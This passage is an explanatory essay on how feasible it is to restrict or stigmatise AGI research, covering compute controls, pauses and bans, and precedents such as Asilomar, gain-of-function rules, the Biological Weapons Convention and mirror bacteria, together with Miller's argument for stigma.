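# How feasible it is to stigmatise or restrict AGI research

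## What it would mean to restrict AGI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Restricting AGI research means using rules, agreements or social pressure to slow, limit or stop work towards such a system. Proposals range from public disapproval of researchers to prison sentences, and their proponents usually fear that humans would lose control of a sufficiently capable system. The related term "superintelligence" means an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly all domains.

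For a long time, restricting AGI research was a subject for philosophers and a few small institutes. It reached legislatures in 2026, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Late that year Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a law to slow AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Feasibility and desirability need separate arguments. Whether restriction is feasible depends on practical matters, such as who would have to stop, what an inspector could see, and how quickly somebody else could catch up.

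### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer needs specialised chips, very large amounts of text and other data, algorithms (the methods by which the model learns), people skilled enough to devise and run them, and money. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes recent advances to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets.

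Every restriction makes one or more of the inputs to AGI research scarcer or riskier to use. Export controls and limits on data centres affect access to chips. Stigma, meaning moral disapproval strong enough to cost people status or jobs, affects the supply of skilled people. Limits on publishing affect the spread of algorithms, and campaigns aimed at investors affect funding. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists ways to slow the field that cover researchers, funders, hardware and publishing, but none directed at data.

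Compute is the calculating work that chips do, and it is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Work on this scale requires buildings, power lines and rare equipment, which governments can try to control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out in a 2026 essay that the most advanced chips depend on a handful of firms, including ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips.

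A model acquires its abilities through training, and inference is running the finished model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for succeeding at tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from this refinement. A legal limit that counted only pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of the progress. Even a limit on all training would leave existing models running.

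Algorithmic progress means improved methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. He uses this to work out how long the leading developer could halt before a rogue project caught up. A project with one tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 10), which takes a little over two years at eight months each. A project with one hundredth needs twice as many halvings, which takes about four and a half years. Across the confidence interval, the project with one tenth would need between 17 months and nearly four years.

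These figures are based on the assumption that methods keep improving at their previous pace while the leader makes no progress. Carlsmith expects a real pause to slow this improvement, since fewer people would work on capabilities, with less compute for experiments. AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. In either case, a fixed ceiling on compute becomes less effective over time, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

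### Four different aims

People who favour restricting AGI research have different aims, and a measure that is enough for one aim may be useless for another.

The most modest aim is to slow development without stopping it. Amodei's legislative outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, and he says Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers graded limits on research compute, plus a tax on deployment, to a pause, arguing that a pause does not maximise the time available at the capability levels that matter most. Slowing succeeds if dangerous systems arrive some months or a few years later than they otherwise would. It can succeed despite a fair amount of cheating, because a violator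 with a small stock of chips shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. Grace complains that people treat a regulation as worthless if it would not obstruct every dangerous project, and her complaint is justified when the aim is to slow development.

A pause stops certain work until somebody meets a condition, so the condition largely determines how hard the pause is to sustain. One example is a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US House in September 2026, which has not become law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a tenth or less of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety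 rules. A government can meet that condition by hiring people and writing regulations. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, backs a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This condition is much harder to meet, and nobody can predict when it will be.

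To succeed, a pause must continue after the condition for starting it has been met. Those who stop need ongoing assurance that their rivals have stopped too, because anyone who continues in secret gains ground every month. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. His support therefore depends on verification, the means of checking that others are keeping to an agreement.

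Prohibiting only superintelligence would leave ordinary AI legal, but it would require more certainty than slowing research or pausing it temporarily. A single undetected project that succeeded would defeat the ban, so confidence that nobody was building superintelligence would have to be nearly complete and last indefinitely. The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the same bill, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches humans is AGI, so this wording would make AGI illegal. The Standard's account of the House bill instead describes AI that surpasses humans in most fields, which might leave AGI legal. The bill also combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced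 systems below that threshold, so people can easily argue about one while meaning the other.

The remaining aim is to keep the option to restrict later, which requires no delay today. Carlsmith calls it "building the brakes", which means preparing a way to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines which world events and changes in AI development could take this option away from governments. The aim is met if a government that decided to stop the most advanced work could do so at short notice. The government would need to know where the large stocks of chips are, so the cheating that matters most is building hidden stocks before any decision to stop.

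### How the argument developed

Much of the pessimism about restriction goes back to an idea that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the Technological Completion Conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Bostrom argued that even a technology everyone neglects becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. This reasoning applies well to computing.

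Bostrom did not present the conjecture as a certainty. It would be false if some capability proved too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people never developed a technology they could have developed. It also concerns only the long run. Bostrom accepted that funding decisions change which capabilities come sooner, that the order of arrival can affect the outcome, and that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture is therefore a reason to doubt that a permanent ban on AGI could hold while other science continues, but it has no bearing on whether a government could delay AGI by five years.

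In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the remedies proposed up to that time. They treated regulating research and relinquishing the technology as separate families of proposals and judged them differently. The regulatory proposals they described included review boards modelled on those that oversee medical studies, with powers from supervision to outright bans, and a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. They saw serious obstacles to regulation: a single uncooperative country might undo its effect, nobody had found a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, and developers who privately thought the rules silly would follow only their letter. They still supported regulation, because other technologies had come under international rules and because they thought an arms race towards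 AGI was one of the worst possible outcomes.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected proposals for relinquishment, such as outlawing AGI or, as Berglas suggested, limiting the power of new processors and destroying existing ones. They found no case in which the world had permanently given up a general, multi-purpose technology, and no theoretical reason to expect one.

Part of their survey is out of date. Several writers it cites thought that AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would therefore be easier to hide. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP do not fit that picture, at least for now. The survey only briefly mentions Branwen's observation that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, but much later thinking is based on it. The objection to permanently giving up a general technology still stands, because it does not depend on how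 large the machines are.

In 2022 Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, criticised people who already believed that AI might kill everyone. In her experience, they had spent years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed attempts to slow AI as too ambitious to consider. By slowing AI she meant reducing its overall speed, shifting effort from riskier to safer work, or halting certain categories of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She argued that societies fairly often hold back valuable technologies out of caution or distaste, and that a regulator need not understand a field well to slow it down. She concluded only that nobody had good grounds for refusing to think about slowing AI, without claiming to have shown that it was wise.

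Her reply to the fear of an arms race is based on a small model in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. If the opponent abstains, abstaining is better, because it yields 0 while building yields −1 on average. If the opponent builds, building is better, because it yields −6 on average while abstaining yields −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, whereas in an ordinary arms race building is better whatever the opponent does.

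The result depends on the chance of catastrophe. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if that chance is below 45 per cent and never the better choice if it is above 90 per cent. The units are invented, as Grace says, so these percentages should not be applied to the real world. The lesson that does apply is that two rivals who both believe the danger is high can hold back without any external force, provided that each expects the other to do so. Carlsmith reaches a similar result with different numbers, and adds that the most important difficulty in practice is that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush ahead whatever the others do. On this account, restriction depends on persuasion as well as enforcement.

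Carlsmith's essay gives the fullest of these accounts of how restraint might work. He distinguishes restraint by one developer from collective restraint. A leading company can "burn" its lead by slowing down, but only until others catch up, and if a company drops out, the others can continue. Collective restraint needs a regulator or an agreement. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation even within one country, where the state already certifies aircraft and nuclear plants, but he sees harder problems between rival states. Inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a secret team working on algorithms. An international body that approved further development as safe would also have to see one rival's technical secrets while employing people from another.

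He guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He doubts that restraint could last for decades. His guess relies on AI development currently needing enormous amounts of compute, and it assumes political will, which he considers the first and most central bottleneck.

### The levers

The proposed ways to restrict AGI research differ in who has to act and which research input they affect. Each also depends on a condition that might not hold.

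| Lever | Who acts | Main input affected | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Researchers, universities, funders, the public | Skilled people, and money | Disapproval spreads within the field itself and outweighs the pay and prestige on offer |
| Licence or legal ban | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Chips, through the training runs that developers may carry out | The law can define what it forbids, and developers cannot escape it by moving abroad |
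| Compute control | Governments, chip makers, data-centre operators | Chips | Dangerous training still needs large, visible sites, and the ceiling falls as algorithms improve |
| Laboratory limits | The leading AI companies | Skilled people and algorithms inside those companies | Competitors are well behind or accept the same limits |
| Research restriction | Governments, funders, journals | Algorithms | Authorities can recognise dangerous research and detect it without surveillance that the public would reject |
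| International agreement | States, above all the United States and China | Chips first, and algorithms as far as inspectors can check | Each rival prefers a joint halt to a race, and can discover violations in time to respond |

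## What earlier restraints on research achieved

Valuable technologies can sometimes be held back for a long time, although a common objection to all of these levers is that they cannot. Grace gives the example of strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Valuable work can also stall without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but according to Grace nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

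Money and need therefore do not make a technology inevitable. It is much harder to say how often deliberate restraint succeeds and how long its success lasts.

### Maas's study of technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, surveys cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising at the time. His working list has about 160 candidates, though Maas says many need much more analysis.

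Some of the delays were accidental. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union deliberately gave up radiological weapons ("death dust"), even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to applied computing.

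Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody built are hard to see. People remember a dangerous new weapon and the treaty that failed to stop it, but few remember a design that was never built. Some decisions left no public record. When a state abandons a project, later observers often assume that the technology would never have worked, so they don't count the decision as restraint.

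An opposite bias may be just as large. Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his list doesn't measure how often attempts to hold back a technology succeed. Calculating that would also require a count of the attempts that failed. Even if all 160 candidates were real successes, they could have come from 200 attempts or from 8,000.

Many of the candidates also have other possible explanations. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car in the United States to culture, since buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, and if that was the real reason, the case has no bearing on restraint. Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge thought a technology unworkable or too expensive, and that concern about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion appears to have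 been decisive in only a few.

Most nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb, yet nine states have nuclear weapons today. That would be a good result for a policy meant to limit the number of owners, but a ban on superintelligence would have to ensure that nobody built it, and by that standard nuclear restraint failed.

Counting cases cannot settle the matter, so it is more useful to examine a few closely. The best-known attempts to restrain research are in biology. They differ in how many people could do the research, how much it cost to start, how valuable it was to companies and armies, how easily others could detect a violation, and how much experts agreed about the harm.

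### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with it until somebody had assessed the dangers. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour viruses into them. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have violated it.

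In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced a moratorium of about seven months on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and a few remained off limits. ORF Middle East credits the conference with influencing the US rules for this research and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

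The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued those rules in 1976. It relaxed many of them within a few years because the work turned out to be less dangerous than Berg's committee had feared, but it kept the framework for nearly 50 years. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes to replace it. Institutions must follow the rules as a condition of NIH funding (NIH 2026), so a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore them.

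Circumstances in 1974 favoured the moratorium. Although the technique was not especially expensive, few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials. Their leaders mostly knew one another, and they relied on the same public funders. The technique had great commercial potential, but nobody was selling anything yet. Genentech, which turned it into a business, was founded in 1976. A scientist who broke the moratorium in private would have had trouble publishing the result, and so would have gained little credit for it. Experts agreed that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous, and that a short delay would do little harm.

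Researchers who observed the moratorium could also expect to resume their work once they had agreed on safety rules. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a brief pause that scientists can end by meeting a condition, but a weak one for a ban.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Reproductive cloning means producing a child with almost the same genes as an existing person. It became a practical concern in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning in the following years, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. However, Chinese scientists announced in January 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys, which suggests that the remaining technical obstacles could be overcome.

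Grace regards human cloning and genetic modification as a notable case of restraint because countries barely pursue them, without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks they would make those countries more competitive. That advantage is speculative. A cloned child, or one born from an embryo with heritable edits to its DNA, would take about twenty years to grow up, and no government has had reason to fear that a rival would gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

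The restraint on genome editing has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese government guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Several scientists abroad had learned of his plans beforehand, and none made them public.

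Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned He Jiankui almost at once for creating gene-edited babies, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentencing him to three years in prison and fining him three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to produce edited babies, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

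He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and standard laboratory equipment, so many people could have done the same. Very few tried, probably because there was little money in it and almost every expert thought the technique too unsafe to use on embryos that would become children. Disapproval and law seem to have discouraged imitators, but they did not stop He Jiankui, who was determined and expected admiration. The authorities learned of the violation only after the children had been born. Punishment after the event is a reasonable deterrent when one violation harms a few people, but it would be of little use against a violation that could harm everybody.

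### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that an altered microbe could escape and start a pandemic. The dispute became public in 2011, after teams in the Netherlands and the United States made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets.

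In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. A broader oversight policy followed in 2024. Just as that policy was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt, and NIH's *Implementation Update* said the agency would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House then missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

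The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it to evade treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project merely has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it and find that it falls outside the prohibition before an agency can fund it. Researchers first classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the declarations in which they report no such risk. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

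The prohibition covers only federal money. Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous work that other funders support, but institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote in the policy, only new legislation could stop all such research by US organisations. The law firm Jones Day (2026) was still pointing out that gap in November.

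US officials have also had trouble defining what they want to stop. Their earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, which made the boundary clear but allowed scientists to avoid review by working on an unlisted microbe. The new policy uses a definition based on possible outcomes instead, which Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes as the policy's most important conceptual change. This closes the loophole but makes it harder for researchers to know what they may do. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

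There is already evidence of overreach. Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remain on hold, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*. About half of them involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Officials also halted antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) also objects to the breadth of the definitions and warns that shutting down the work they cover would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

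The United States has shown that a government can quickly stop research it funds, but it has had much less success deciding which research to stop. Scientists never agreed on whether the danger outweighed the benefit, so the rules changed repeatedly. The covid-19 pandemic, whose origin remains in dispute, increased political pressure for restrictions but did not end the scientific disagreement. Laboratories in other countries could continue their research throughout.

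### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. More than 180 states have joined. It does not forbid research as such, and unlike some nuclear arms treaties, it has no routine inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little sacrifice from the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons and ended the country's offensive programme in 1969. American officials doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. No legitimate industry depended on selling biological weapons.

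The Soviet Union, by contrast, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, even though it was one of the three states that administered the treaty documents. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was civilian biotechnology. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them.

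Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention had come into force. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their programme too. A false belief that a rival is cheating can be enough to make a state cheat, as in Grace's model of an AI race.

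Several governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch violators and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Biological work is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a weapons facility doesn't have to be very large.

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than 50 years, and no state openly claims a right to biological weapons. Most states that could develop them appear not to have done so, although it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty and how much to the weapons' limited military usefulness. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades, and the other parties had no reliable way to detect it.

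### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with these forms reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems.

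On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to the creation of mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. Mirror bacteria also had a possible commercial use, because companies could have grown them to produce large quantities of mirror-image drugs, as The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains.

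The signatories had the advantage of acting early. They estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investment. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they did not believe anyone was still trying. No company therefore had to give up an existing product, and few scientists had to abandon work in progress.

Their boundary is also fairly clear. It excludes mirror cells that can live and reproduce independently but allows separate mirror molecules, which have promising medical uses. The steps between the two are harder to deal with. Participants at a US National Academies workshop on mirror biology discussed how to govern the milestones on the way to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. ECOticias reports that participants in meetings during 2025 agreed about the danger of a living mirror microbe but were still debating how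 to handle earlier-stage research.

By 2026 several organisations had acted on the call. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refuse to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal funding. But no government had banned it by law, according to the *Science* report that 虎嗅网 translated, and some scientists thought a ban premature. The technical obstacles were also shrinking. The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts.

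Experts widely agree that mirror bacteria would be dangerous, but nobody has ever observed one. KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* mentions a caution from British scientific advisers that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Settling the matter by experiment with a complete mirror bacterium would require creating the organism that scientists want to avoid.

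In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent the creation of mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND expects few reliable warning signs and thinks the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. Some people might proceed because they dismissed the warnings, trusted their own precautions or wanted a weapon. RAND recommends early cooperation with rival scientific powers, especially China, because an effort confined to allies could provoke competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

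This restraint has succeeded so far. The US funding ban came less than two years after the scientists' warning. But the norm is untested, because nobody is yet able to break it.

### How AI research compares

The table compares the five cases with research towards AGI. The entries are rough judgements of each field at the time people tried to restrain it.

| Field | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Commercial and military value | Visibility of violations | Expert agreement on the harm |
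|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few, and closely connected | Fairly low | Large commercial value in prospect; some military value | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Agreement that the risk was unknown |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Many for editing, fewer for cloning | Fairly low | Small commercial value; no clear military value | Low until somebody announces a birth | High on current safety, lower on whether to allow it eventually |
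| Gain-of-function research | Many specialised laboratories | Moderate | Little direct commercial value; some military value | Low | Low |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Moderate for a state | No legal market; disputed military value | Low | High |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | High at present | Possible drug production; doubtful military value | Low | High, with some dissent |
| Research towards AGI | Few at the frontier, many behind it | Very high at the frontier, but falling for any given capability | Very high for both | High for large computing sites, low for work on algorithms | Low |

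AI research is easier to restrict than biological research in two ways. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and they need large, conspicuous sites to do it. A government could locate those sites more easily than the Soviet Union's rivals could identify a biological weapons plant among pharmaceutical factories. Algorithmic progress may erode this advantage.

The value of AI is a much greater obstacle than any that these biological restraints overcame. Maas names several features that seem to have helped individual countries or organisations hold back: a long road to an uncertain reward, no profitable uses along the way, control by one institution, and public aversion. He finds them absent or weaker in AI. Developers can sell each intermediate model to fund the next, and several companies are competing to build AGI. He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that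 made international weapons bans possible.

Human cloning is the case least similar to AGI research, since it offers little profit and no strategic advantage. The appeal to avoid creating mirror bacteria is closer to the argument for prohibiting superintelligence, because both are based on the concern that the first success could be irreversible. But supporters of the mirror bacteria appeal acted before there was an industry to protect, and leading specialists joined them. Researchers still disagree about whether AGI would be catastrophic, and many leading specialists are employed to build it.

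Gain-of-function research resembles AGI research in that experts are divided over it, the work has real benefits, and a definition that catches every dangerous project also catches harmless ones. Legislators who try to define dangerous AI research are likely to face the same choice between a precise rule that developers can evade and a broad one that stops useful work. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel for rivalry between states. Its history suggests that a treaty on AGI would need a way to detect a large secret programme, particularly as governments would be more tempted by AI than they were by anthrax.

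Of the earlier cases, recombinant DNA best matches AI's commercial promise, with uses across medicine, agriculture and industry. Scientists stopped certain experiments for seven months and then continued under safety rules, but they did not give up the technique. This is consistent with Sotala and Yampolskiy's pessimism about relinquishment.

Scientists and governments have therefore sometimes managed to restrain valuable research. Scientists have voluntarily paused work for months, and the US government withheld money from some virus experiments for three years. Restraint on human cloning has lasted since the late 1990s, and the ban on biological weapons has survived for half a century despite an enormous violation. Restraint lasted longest where the technology had few buyers or doubtful military value, and where most experts thought its use wrong or dangerous. Five cases are too few to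 separate the effects of these conditions, since low value and broad agreement often occurred together.

These precedents make a short pause or slower development of AGI more plausible than a lasting ban. A halt of several years would require companies to give up large revenues and governments to give up a possible military advantage, and none of the five restraints had to withstand both pressures. Supporters of a halt would need much broader agreement about the danger than exists now, or would have to use the one clear advantage they have with AI, which is that developers can train the largest models in only a few places.

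## How social stigma could slow AGI research

Campaigners can try to stigmatise AGI research without waiting for a new law. Condemnation first lowers the status of the work. Graduates who might have joined an AI company work elsewhere, and some staff leave because friends or relatives disapprove of their work. Investors worry about their own reputations, and universities turn down joint projects. Politicians find that they lose votes by defending the industry, so they stop protecting it from regulation.

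Any of these steps can fail. Engineers may care much more about what other engineers think than about what the public thinks. Investors may dislike a company's reputation and still buy its shares. Condemnation slows research only if it changes the behaviour of people whose help the company needs and cannot easily replace.

### Miller's argument

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could make AGI much less likely to arrive by 2043. He thought forecasters focused on how hard AGI was to build and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing. He believed public hostility could slow AI more than even the harshest global regulation.

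Miller expected ordinary uses of AI to start the backlash. Lawyers, accountants, programmers and other professionals would lose their jobs and would have the education and time to organise. Sexual uses such as deepfake pornography would cause disgust, and criminals or terrorists would use AI to hurt people. Generations of stories about dangerous machines had already prepared the public to blame AI in general.

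He described four ways the backlash would affect the laboratories. Researchers would leave, because they are used to admiration and can find well-paid work in fields such as cybersecurity or computer games. Investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling would avoid AI too, and disapproval of a laboratory would spread to its parent company and lower that company's share price. Suppliers, from cloud-computing firms to lawyers and landlords, would refuse to serve the laboratories. Governments would find it easier to pass and enforce laws against work that most citizens considered evil.

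Miller thought that a government would not need to watch every computer, because citizens who regarded AGI development as evil would do much of the monitoring by watching their own friends, relatives and colleagues and reporting what they saw. This would probably work better against a well-known company than against a secret project, since a neighbour may know where somebody works without knowing what the work is for. Even insiders often stay silent, as He Jiankui's confidants and most staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

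Miller contrasts stigma with regulation, but he also thinks that each strengthens the other. His example is chemical weapons, which states found fairly easy to ban after the public had seen their effects in the First World War. Conversely, many US states legalised cannabis after disapproval of it faded. Miller thinks that global regulation of AI is probably impossible without global stigma, so he is partly claiming that stigma would make strong laws possible.

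### Objections and replies

Some of Miller's critics think the stigma would have to be nearly universal, about as strong as the taboo on incest. Pornography, gambling and drugs all carry some stigma but are large industries. Cybercrime requires skilled people and still flourishes where governments tolerate it. Miller replied that a small crew can make a pornographic film with a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas an AI developer needs far more capital, a skilled team and access to cloud computing, and that disapproval could cut off any of these. His reply is reasonable for frontier models but weaker for existing capabilities, because algorithmic progress makes them cheaper to reproduce. Casinos also count against his argument, since they obtain the large investments, prominent premises and public licences they need despite the stigma.

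Another objection is that AI is too useful and too varied to become taboo. When an application causes outrage, the public may blame the company that made it, while other AI companies condemn it and keep their reputations. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them if it came to see AGI as evil. He accepted that narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) has clearer benefits. But the leading companies sell useful assistants based on the same models they hope to develop into AGI, so customers who disapprove of AGI still help fund it when they pay for an assistant.

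Miller says that political hostility crippled stigmatised academic fields such as behaviour genetics and intelligence research, despite their promise. One critic answered that these fields are small and have little money behind them, and that the hostility never came close to what he imagines for AI. Miller points out that researchers in such fields have learned to endure disapproval, while AI researchers have had no practice. That weakness may be temporary, because if the stigma lasted, AI companies would gradually fill with people who did not mind it.

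Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to put up with disapproval. Miller concedes that campaigners cannot take away salaries or shares, but he thinks they can take away the job's prestige, and that many researchers would then move to a respectable field with similar pay. Whether they would move depends on how similar the pay is, and a company that loses prestige can offer more money. Mild stigma would therefore raise the company's hiring costs well before it left posts empty.

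The objection about other countries has become stronger since Miller wrote. He argued in 2023 that the United States was the only significant country in AGI development, so American companies could end the race by stopping. In September 2026, The Irish Times carried a New York Times report that Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, so American companies feared falling behind if they slowed down. Stigma in the United States does not directly affect Chinese laboratories. Scientific norms can cross borders, as they did when Chinese and foreign colleagues condemned He Jiankui, but no country had a national interest in defending him.

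### How many people stigma would have to deter

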